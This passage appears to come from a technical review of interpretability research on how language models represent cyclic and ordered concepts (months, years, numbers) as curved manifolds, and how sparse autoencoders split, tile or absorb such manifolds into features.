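Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace many of these shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the gap between them, and little on which months they are. For each pair of words, they compute

M = (observed rate − expected rate) / (average of the two rates)

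where the expected rate is what one would see if the words occurred independently. A pair that occurs together twice as often as expected scores 1/1.5, or 0.67. Earlier work had shown that word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these scores. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.

We can work out these eigenvectors for the months by hand. We number the months from 0 to 11 and write c(g) for the score of two months that are g apart. The calendar wraps around, so December and January are 1 apart, and c(g) = c(−g). The matrix is therefore circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

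Multiply the matrix by a vector whose entry for month j is cos(30° × j), which completes one wave in a year. The entry of the result for month i is the sum of c(g) × cos(30° × (i + g)) over all the gaps g. The rule for the cosine of a sum turns this into

cos(30° × i) × Σ c(g) cos(30° × g) − sin(30° × i) × Σ c(g) sin(30° × g)

The last sum is zero because the terms for g and −g cancel, and the term for the six-month gap contains the sine of 180°, which is 0. This leaves the original cosine vector multiplied by the number λ = Σ c(g) cos(30° × g), so the cosine vector is an eigenvector. The same steps show that the sine vector is also an eigenvector, with the same λ. Waves that repeat two, three or more times a year are eigenvectors too, with 60°, 90° and so on in place of 30°.

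Suppose the score is 6 for a month with itself and falls by 1 with each month of separation, to 0 for opposite months. The cosine and sine waves that repeat once a year then have an eigenvalue of 14.9. The next largest eigenvalue among the waves is 2, for those that repeat three times a year. A constant vector has the largest eigenvalue, 36, but it adds the same amount to every month, so PCA (principal component analysis) removes it by subtracting the mean.

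Scaling each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the months' positions. The two leading coordinates of month j are then proportional to cos(30° × j) and sin(30° × j), which places the months on a circle in calendar order. In this example, the circle accounts for 83% of the variance. The faster waves account for the rest and appear in other components as patterns that researchers call ripples. This result depends on nearby months having the highest scores. If months three apart occurred together most, as they might in quarterly reports, a faster wave would lead, and January, April, July and October would land on the same spot.

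Unlike months, historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so their waves are different. The leading wave broadly rises from the earliest year to the latest, and the second peaks in the middle. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch, even though time is linear. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months and years in both word embeddings and the internal activations of language models, and a similar pattern for the map of the United States.

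They also removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the time of year affects far more of the matrix than the 144 entries they deleted. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

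The proofs cover only word embeddings, but language models also use context. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer, which word statistics alone don't explain.

### What distance along a curve can mean

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines what the shape of a curve reveals about a concept, which it treats as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates with the number of days between them. If each value has its own direction, and the mapping between values and directions is continuous both ways, the directions form a shape with the same topology as the concept. A cycle becomes a loop and an interval becomes a curve with two ends, however much the model bends or stretches them.

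A further assumption gives the lengths meaning too. Suppose that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions falls in proportion to the squared distance between the values:

cosine similarity ≈ 1 − k × distance²

The squared gap between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), which here is 2k × distance². Each small step along the curve is therefore √(2k) times as long as the distance between the values. These steps add up to a path whose length is proportional to the distance in the concept, though the straight-line gap between far-apart points need not be.

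This also forces long curves to bend. If each year is a vector of length 1 and neighbouring years have a cosine similarity of 0.98, each step has a length of 0.2. The 99 steps from 1900 to 1999 then make a path 19.8 long, but no two of these vectors can be more than 2 apart. In two dimensions, the path would go round a circle more than three times and put unrelated years at nearly the same point, so it needs more dimensions to keep them apart.

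Modell and colleagues tested this on years in GPT-2 and on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years were further apart, so distance along the curve didn't match the number of years between them. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), based on GPT-2's release in 2019, the correlation between distances on this scale and distances along the curve reached 0.99. On the log scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after the simple one had failed, so the result is stronger evidence that some sensible scale fits than that this particular one is right. Dates fitted a plain yearly cycle, with a correlation of 0.97, while colours fitted a colour wheel only weakly.

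They attribute the extra dimensions to later layers reading activations mainly through weighted sums. If a model stores a value z between 0 and 1 on a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z. If it stores the pair (z, z²), which traces a curve, the weighted sum z − z² is 0 at both ends and highest in the middle, so the model can pick out values near the middle. That would make the curve useful to the model, but in the account of Karkada and colleagues, text statistics would produce the curve even if no later layer needed it.

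### Do curves refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Engels and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute only the first. Their paper was originally titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and they added "One-Dimensionally" after other researchers objected that a circle in a plane is still linear in another sense.

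Chris Olah describes that other sense in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he concedes that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated two ideas. In his view, a representation is linear if the model represents several features together by adding their vectors and a stronger feature by scaling its vector. How many dimensions a feature has matters much less to him. Most interpretability methods need little change to handle features with several dimensions, but if addition and scaling fail, researchers have to rethink basic matters such as how to interpret a model's weights.

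Modell and colleagues write an activation as a sum over manifolds, much as Bhalla and colleagues do, but they give each feature a separate strength. The strength scales a unit vector, which moves within the feature's own subspace as the feature's value changes.

The scaling rule restricts what shapes are possible. If Tuesday at full strength is at (0.62, 0.78), then at half strength it must be at (0.31, 0.39), at the same angle from the origin. Every point on the manifold must lie on a ray of this kind. The cone that Engels and colleagues found fits the rule, and so does an experiment in which they moved an activation of Mistral 7B to positions across the weekday plane and found that the angle encoded the day.

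A straight number line may be harder to reconcile with the same rule than a circle is. If position along a direction represents longitude, doubling the vector gives a different longitude rather than a stronger one. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, as opposed to presence-coding, and think these features may be an exception to Olah's kind of linearity. They don't think the circle of months counts against either claim, because their own network produced such a circle by compressing twelve one-dimensional features.

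This leaves open whether the months are one two-dimensional feature or twelve features that share a plane. Olah suggests testing for continuity. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single feature is the more natural description. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B and found that "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "Monday" did, and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday. But adding a weak Sunday feature to a strong Monday feature would also move the point towards Sunday, so the test favours a continuous feature but doesn't rule out separate ones.

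*How to track your tangent space* (2026) also treats activations as sums of points on manifolds, and describes the local shape of these manifolds. A curve is almost straight near any point, so small changes to a concept still follow a direction. This helps explain why linear methods often work on curved concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view, calling the strong claim of linearity "almost certainly false" but linear approximations useful.

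The circles therefore refute the claim that every concept has one fixed direction only if the months, or the weekdays, are a single feature. Either way, the circles are compatible with addition and scaling. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The place in the model matters a great deal for the weekday circle.

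### Features that are whole functions

The features discussed so far have one value at a time, such as a day or a year. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) consider features that have a value at every point of a space, which they call feature fields. For example, a belief about when an event took place assigns a probability to every date.

An ordinary linear probe takes the dot product of one vector with the activation, which gives one number. A linear field probe does this with a vector for every point of the space, so its readings form a function on that space. Yocum and colleagues prove that the arrangement of these vectors determines exactly which functions the model can represent linearly.

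Suppose the vector for date θ is (cos θ, sin θ), with θ going from 0° to 360° over the year. The dot product of an activation (a, b) with this vector is a cos θ + b sin θ, which always has a single peak, so no activation can represent the belief that an event took place in either spring or autumn. If the vectors also have the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the dot product can have two peaks. These faster waves look like ripples in a plot, but they would make such beliefs possible to represent, which is a reason not to dismiss them as noise.

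*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applied such probes to a language model's beliefs about numbers that follow a bell curve, and found that the probes described the belief manifolds very well. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* lists four properties to expect of a field of probes: the probes separate the values well at every layer, their directions vary smoothly with the value, interpolating between them works for values not used in training, and each probe works only for nearby values.

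### Does the model use the curve?

A PCA plot shows the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the directions that later layers use. Any ordered list whose items are less similar the further apart they are in the list is likely to produce an arch or a loop, as the months and years do. A two-dimensional plot can also hide part of the shape. Modell and colleagues replotted the day and month circles from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that they also curve in the third dimension.

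GPT-2 represents days and months on circles but appears unable to calculate with them. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. GPT-2 answered 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

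They then changed the circle in the two more successful models while they ran:

1. They took the activations on the word for the starting day or month, kept the five leading principal components, and fitted a linear probe that maps each day or month to its place on a circle.
2. They replaced the position on the circle with that of another day, say Friday instead of Monday.
3. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of Monday could influence the answer.

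In early layers, this moved the models towards the answer for Friday almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A circle fitted in the plane defined by the SAE features also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it shifted the difference in scores between the old and new answers to −2.01 on average (a negative number favours the new answer), compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When both layer-8 circles were applied at layer 6, the SAE circle gave −2.32 and the directly fitted circle had almost no effect.

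These experiments show that the model can use the circle to identify the day the question starts from, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B finds the answer in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They searched for small subspaces in which swapping activations between two questions changes the answer in the predicted way. The model combines the month and the number at layer 18, on the last token of the question. The circle was clear on the word for the month, but it didn't reliably appear on the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined them.

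At layer 18, the model represents an ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. When they copied from the question about August into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they gave different numbers after copying, whereas on a circle with twelve positions they would have been the same point. In many cases where the model's answer was wrong, it still had the right sum. For example, it answered "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but copying could still reveal the sum of 30.

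Llama-3.1-8B thus represents months on a circle at the start and end of the task, but does the addition in between without using the circle. Engels and colleagues studied other models, but their result is compatible with this finding because they changed only the starting day or month.

Number comparison is similar. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations form a curve, but changing them along a single direction was enough to affect the model's choice. For example, copying activations from a comparison of 60 and 10 into one of 3 and 10 can make the model answer 3. Other tasks do depend on curved shapes, such as counting the characters in a line and addition, where activation patching suggests that models use the number helix.

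The same curve can also serve two purposes. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a minimal attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence, which requires finding that number and then naming it. The model's representations of the numbers formed a curve, and its longest axis, with 70% of the variance, ordered them by size.

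The researchers replaced parts of a number's vector with those of a larger number. When they replaced only the part along the axis that the model used to compare numbers, the model treated the original number as larger at 40% of the positions tested but named the new number at under 1%. When they replaced everything else, it named the new number at 92% and changed the order at under 3%. A linear probe on the vectors explained 98% of the variance in the numbers, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with that axis.

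## How does a sparse autoencoder represent a curve or surface?

An SAE can only reconstruct an activation by adding up fixed directions, each scaled by a strength that is never negative. It therefore needs several features to reconstruct a circle of months or a curve of years, and more than one set of features can do this.

### Rebuilding a circle

Suppose n decoder directions point outwards from the centre of a circle of radius 1, evenly spaced, and only one feature may be active at a time. For a point on the circle at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best strength for that feature is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The worst points lie halfway between two directions, at an angle of π/n (180°/n), where the squared error is sin²(π/n), or 0.50 for 4 directions, 0.146 for 8 and 0.017 for 24. This worst-case error never reaches zero, but with many directions, doubling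 their number cuts it to about a quarter.

If two features can be active at a time, an SAE can reconstruct the circle exactly with four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). For example, the point (−0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × (−1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), and every other point on the circle can be written the same way. The SAE needs opposite pairs only because feature strengths can't be negative.

The solution with one active feature is an example of tiling. Each feature responds to its own stretch of the circle, so the active feature indicates the rough position. The four-direction solution is an example of compact capture, in which the same small group of features represents the whole circle and their activation strengths give the position. These four features would be hard to name individually. If the circle represented the months, for example, the feature for (0, 1) would be active for half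 the year.

The sparsity penalty favours tiling over compact capture, even though compact capture has no reconstruction error here. If the two directions nearest to each point rebuild it exactly, the sum of their strengths averages 1.27 over the circle with 4 directions, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 therefore falls from 0.127 with 4 directions to 0.101 with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this same circle. The loss fell slowly as they added features, and levelled off only after dozens.

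### When has an SAE captured a manifold?

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on manifolds, with only a few manifolds present at once. They assume that each manifold lies in a flat space with a small number of dimensions, k. They say an SAE captures a manifold to precision ε if the same group of at most k features can, by its contributions alone, rebuild every point on the manifold to within ε.

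Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which this is possible. It uses the coherence of the decoder, μ, which is the largest cosine similarity between any two of its directions, ignoring the sign. Suppose that k decoder directions span the manifold's flat space, that the SAE rebuilds the manifold with an error of at most e, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Then an idealised sparse coding procedure with the same decoder captures the manifold to a precision proportional to e. μ must be below 1/3 for a circle (k = 2) and below 1/5 for a sphere (k = 3).

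The proof compares two combinations of decoder directions. One uses only the k directions and gives the point exactly. The other is the sparse code, which may include other features and gives nearly the same point. Their difference therefore decodes to a vector no longer than e. If the decoder directions are far enough from parallel, this difference can't have much strength on features outside the group, so dropping those features adds little error. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k − 1)μ), which for a circle is 1.4 when μ is 0.1 and 10 when μ is 0.3.

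The idealised procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, differs substantially from a trained SAE. It repeatedly picks the direction that best fits the remaining part of the activation, whereas a real encoder must choose all its features in a single pass. Matching pursuit can also use negative strengths. The four-direction solution for the circle contains opposite directions, so its coherence is 1 and it fails the theorem's condition, even though it reconstructs the circle exactly.

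Coherence is also a maximum over all pairs of decoder directions, so one pair of similar directions is enough to break the condition. The groups of related features in the Mistral-7B SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.5, would break it even for a circle. The theorem shows that straight directions can capture a curve compactly, but it gives little reason to expect that the SAEs researchers train will do so.

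An SAE that has more than k features to spare for a manifold need not keep reusing one group. Bhalla and colleagues call the alternatives tiling, and distinguish two forms:

- In **shattering**, each feature covers its own region, with hardly any overlap. Moving along the manifold switches one feature off and the next one on. They compare this to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot.
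- In **dilution**, several features are active at every point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. Each region has redundant cover, and the whole manifold often takes about ten times as many features as it has dimensions.

All of these can have a low reconstruction error, so the training loss doesn't show which one an SAE has learned. But they differ in which features are active together. Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, a statistical model of linked on–off units, to search for groups of features from these patterns.

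### A test with known shapes

To see which arrangement SAEs learn, Bhalla and colleagues first built 48 manifolds of their own: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled these to the same size, placed each at random in a 128-dimensional space, and added up points from four manifolds at a time to make 2 million training examples. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

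They scored each SAE with what they call the restricted R²:

1. Run a million new examples through the SAE. For a given manifold, keep the examples in which it is present, along with its true contribution to each one.
2. Find the decoder direction that accounts for the most variance in the true contributions. Subtract what it accounts for, find the next direction, and continue until there are n.
3. Set the strengths of all other features to zero and decode.
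4. Compute R² = 1 − (squared error) / (variance of the true contributions).

If R² is close to 1 when n equals the manifold's ambient dimension, the SAE has captured the manifold compactly.

The SAE captured manifolds best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, it used the same features for unrelated manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues classify this as shattering, though the result is messier than one feature per region. With more, many redundant features became active on each point, which is called dilution.

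The peak at four active features is odd, because four random manifolds occupy 10.5 dimensions on average, based on the dimensions of the eight shapes, and four features can't reconstruct all of that exactly. In another analysis of these SAEs, the groups of features that tend to be active together matched the true manifolds most cleanly when 8 to 16 features could be active, which is more consistent with that dimension count. The test is also probably easier than a language model would be. All 48 manifolds together need 126 dimensions and the space has 128, so there is barely any need for superposition.

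The score can be low even when an SAE captures a manifold compactly. For an SAE that uses the four-direction solution for the circle, the procedure picks (1, 0) and then (0, 1), because (−1, 0) accounts for no variance that (1, 0) hasn't already covered. Those two features alone reconstruct only a quarter of the circle exactly and give an R² of 0.5, although the full SAE reconstructs the whole circle exactly. The procedure also doesn't favour the two missing features in its next picks. A low score with k features is therefore weaker evidence against compact capture than it seems.

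### Ages, colours and years in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on the 4,096-dimensional activations of layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used five designs (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and trained on 500 million tokens from The Pile. They kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To trace the manifolds, they wrote sentences from templates and collected the activation on the last token of each sentence. For example, 99 sentences give a person's age, 150 give a temperature and 199 name a year.

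They computed the restricted R² again, averaged over manifolds and SAEs. It rose as they allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifolds' ambient dimensions. They conclude that the SAEs dilute the manifolds. As before, the score doesn't detect opposite pairs, and in a real model nobody knows the true contributions. Activations on the template sentences can also vary for reasons unrelated to age or temperature, and accounting for that variation takes extra features.

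Individual features give more direct evidence. For each SAE, Bhalla and colleagues took the ten main features for years and plotted how strongly each responded to every year, producing what neuroscientists call tuning curves. Each feature responded to a limited stretch of years, rising and falling smoothly, and the stretches overlapped considerably. In compact capture, a feature would vary broadly over the whole range.

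In most SAEs, though, some features responded to the last digit of the year, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Many of the year features were therefore not simple patches of the curve. Dividing up a helix this way takes fewer features. Covering 199 years with one feature per year would take 199 features, but pairing 10 features for the last digit with about 20 for the decade could do it with about 30. Someone who found the feature for years ending in 7 might take it for a feature about the digit, and would learn nothing from it about the shape of the curve.

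Bhalla and colleagues also found that different SAEs preserved much the same shape for a given manifold while using different features to do so.

### What each design assumes about shape

Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the circle formed by the days of the week, and coloured each point by its most active feature. Each day had its own region. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it with straight cuts.

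In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) had derived this kind of difference from how the encoders work. They describe the last step of a ReLU or TopK encoder as replacing a list of feature strengths with the nearest allowed list. A ReLU SAE allows any list without negative numbers, and a TopK SAE also sets a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. These rules determine each feature's receptive field, which is the region of activation space where the feature is active.

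A ReLU feature is active wherever x · w + b is above zero, which is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU feature is also active on a half-space, but the boundary is shifted. A TopK feature is active when its value is among the k largest, so its region also depends on all the other features. That region is made up of pyramids that spread out from a point.

| Design | Region where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
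|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | half-space | those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | pyramids | those that differ in angle and need equal numbers of features |
| SpaDE | surroundings of a point | those that lie far apart |

Hindupur and colleagues tested the half-space assumption with six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the other five, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three.

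The F1 score measures how well a single feature matches a single cluster. It combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that fall in the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster that activates the feature). ReLU and JumpReLU features reached the maximum of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. A feature that points straight at an inner cluster scores 0.5 because it also responds to the two neighbouring outer clusters. For example, if the inner cluster is at (1, 0), its outer neighbours are at (1.5, 2.6) and (1.5, −2.6), which are further along the same direction. The feature's recall is then 1 and its precision is 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5. A tilted boundary could exclude one neighbour and reach 0.67, but the trained SAEs didn't learn one.

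TopK did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster. The clusters differ in angle, so the theory suggests it should have coped better.

TopK's other assumption, that all concepts need the same number of features, failed more clearly. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs used the same number of features on each, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when that number exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features for the larger clusters. BatchTopK drops the assumption by letting the number of features vary from token to token, but they did not test it.

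Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), an SAE without either restriction. Each of its features has a prototype, a point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and turns the distances into feature strengths that are never negative and add up to 1. Only features with nearby prototypes are active, and the number of active features can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer clusters. It also reached an F1 of 1 for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for a few of the ten image classes in a test on the vision model DINOv2.

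These tests all used concepts that exclude one another, like noun and verb. Language model activations are thought to contain several concepts at once, and Bhalla and colleagues proved that designs based on points fail in this case. Suppose an activation is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, in separate planes. A prototype near such activations must represent a particular pair of positions, one on each circle. If eight positions per circle are enough, directions can cover the circles separately with 16 features, but prototypes need 64, one for each pair. None of the 64 lies near either circle, since each includes a contribution from both. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the five other designs.

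### Can a few manifolds use up an SAE?

Every feature that an SAE spends on a finer tiling of one manifold is unavailable for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues worked out how much this could matter in very large SAEs, by adapting a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks. They treat training as a problem of allocation. Concept i is present with probability pᵢ, the SAE gives it nᵢ of its N features, and the average loss when the concept is present is Lᵢ(nᵢ). If each feature serves only one concept, and the concepts lie in orthogonal subspaces, the total loss is

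p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

A concept that is simply present or absent needs only one feature. If all concepts were like this, an SAE with N features would learn the N most common ones. On a manifold, each additional feature may still help a little. Michaud and colleagues model the loss with n features on a manifold as L(n) = n^(−β), where a small β means the loss keeps falling slowly as features are added. They also assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a large α means the most common concepts account for most occurrences.

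One more feature on concept i lowers the loss by about pᵢ × β × nᵢ^(−(1+β)). In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every concept that has features, since otherwise it would pay to move a feature from one to another. This gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is less than α, the exponent is below −1 and the sum of these terms over all concepts is finite, so the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the features however large the SAE becomes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, about a third of all features go to the most common manifold and about 70% to the top ten. The number of concepts that receive any features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), which here is N^0.7, so an SAE ten times as large finds about five times as many concepts. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N.

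Even a single manifold can take up most of an SAE's features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million features went to the manifold. A β of 0.05 reproduces this figure. The SAE stops adding features to the manifold when another one there would reduce the loss no more than a feature for a new concept would, so β × n^(−1.05) = m^(−1.5), where n is the number of features on the manifold and m is the number of concepts found. With n = 97 million, m is about 2.9 million.

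Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, and neither is well known. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues looked at how often features are active in two of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. On a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, the slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own formula, however, the slope should be −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. The model doesn't allow a negative α, and such a value would point away from the harmful case. Tiling would also distort the slope, because it splits a common concept among many rarer features, so the measurement can't show whether real SAEs fall into the harmful case. Their other estimate of α, from how quickly language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34, and they call it highly speculative.

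To estimate β, they trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where all points are the same distance from the centre. In six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features, with a β of about 0.05. That β would be low enough to cause trouble whichever of their estimates of α is correct.

When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis, as in the four-direction solution for the circle. They consider this the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause runaway tiling. A varying distance is also more realistic if features follow the scaling rule in Anthropic's 2024 update, as the weekday cone in Mistral 7B appears to.

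The half-spaces that Hindupur and colleagues describe may explain why radius makes such a difference. To tile a circle of radius 1 with eight features, each feature can have a threshold of cos 22.5°, or 0.92, so that it is active only for points within 22.5 degrees of its direction. A point at radius 2 activates every feature within 62.5 degrees, which is two or three at once, and a point at radius 0.5 activates none. The tiling therefore works only at radius 1, whereas the four-direction solution works at every radius.

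Michaud and colleagues found the plateau with ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, both of which use thresholds. A TopK encoder without bias terms ranks features in the same order at every radius, so it could keep tiling, and their reassuring result may not apply to it.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of crowding in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. If an SAE tiles a circle with 26 or more features, each has a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Decoder directions had closer neighbours than random directions would, but few had one that close. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 features did. In the SAE where they examined these features, the neighbour of each one was dead, or never active in 250 million tokens. Many of the live ones responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before the sparsity penalty eliminated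 some of the features.

This makes heavy tiling of circles unlikely in that model, but it is much weaker evidence about surfaces with more dimensions. A sphere in eight dimensions has room for over 100,000 directions with no two that close together, and β was lowest on such spheres. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama is a milder problem, since an SAE can spread a manifold over several times more features than necessary and still have most of its capacity left.

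### Using small subspaces instead of directions

If SAEs have trouble with curves because they build them from single directions, one remedy is to group the features into blocks of a few directions each, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do in *Structuring Sparsity*. For each activation, their block-sparse featurizer ranks the blocks by the length of their contributions and keeps the top few. All the strengths within a chosen block can be nonzero, and they can be negative. A block of two directions can therefore represent a whole circle without pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. The sparsity rule also no longer favours tiling the circle, because any position on it uses only one block.

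In a test much like that of Bhalla and colleagues, which added known manifolds together, single blocks recovered the manifolds with an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. Some of this gap comes from how the comparison is set up, because a single SAE feature, with one direction and no negative strengths, can't reach an R² above 0.25 on a circle centred at the origin, however well the whole SAE rebuilds the circle.

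*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made a fairer comparison on 128 artificial concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved. Single SAE features scored 0.36. Grouping the SAE's features by how they were active together raised the score to 0.65, while blocks scored 0.77. When some concepts were made to occur together more often, the best grouping of SAE features fell to 0.59, but the blocks stayed at 0.77.

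The blocks still split some manifolds, usually in two. The two halves were nearly orthogonal, so each block covered different dimensions of the manifold rather than a different stretch of it. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this, and when Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight active blocks instead of four, concepts no longer fitted in a single block. A new selection rule, which stops blocks with overlapping directions from being active together, raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%. Jerpelea and Ananthram didn't report testing the rule on real models, but they found that ordinary block-sparse featurizers trained on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP split most concepts among several blocks.

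## Do features belong to the model or to the autoencoder?

An SAE can divide one curve into features in many ways with little difference in training loss, so the boundaries of some features must come from the autoencoder. If this were true of most features, a list of them would describe the autoencoder more than the model. Researchers test this by training SAEs on the same model with different sizes, random starting weights or training data, and checking which features reappear.

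### Splitting and absorption

A broad feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for mathematics, for example, may split into features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a split in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Such splits do little harm, because the two features together still cover tokens that start with the letter in either case.

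Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents "starts with a" by the direction (1, 0) and the word "apple" by (0, 1). The activation for "apple" is then (1, 1). An SAE with these two decoder directions reconstructs it with both features at strength 1. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct it with the second feature alone, at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts the active features (one instead of two) or adds up their strengths (1.41 instead of 2). An encoder column of (1, −1) keeps the first feature at 1 for other words that start with a and turns it off for "apple". The first feature still looks like "starts with a", but it stays off wherever a narrower feature has absorbed it.

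Chanin and colleagues examined a real case in a layer-3 SAE for Gemma-2-2b. One feature seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on the token "short", while a feature for the word "short" does. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's similarity. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. Removing it had no significant effect if the probe's direction had first been subtracted from it.

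Absorption arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies starting with S. A small SAE recovered four artificial concepts perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorbed one of them when another occurred only alongside it. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

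In every case counted, a linear probe could still read the first letter from the activation, so the model represents the letter on those tokens too. The gaps come from the SAE.

### Do the same features return with a different seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

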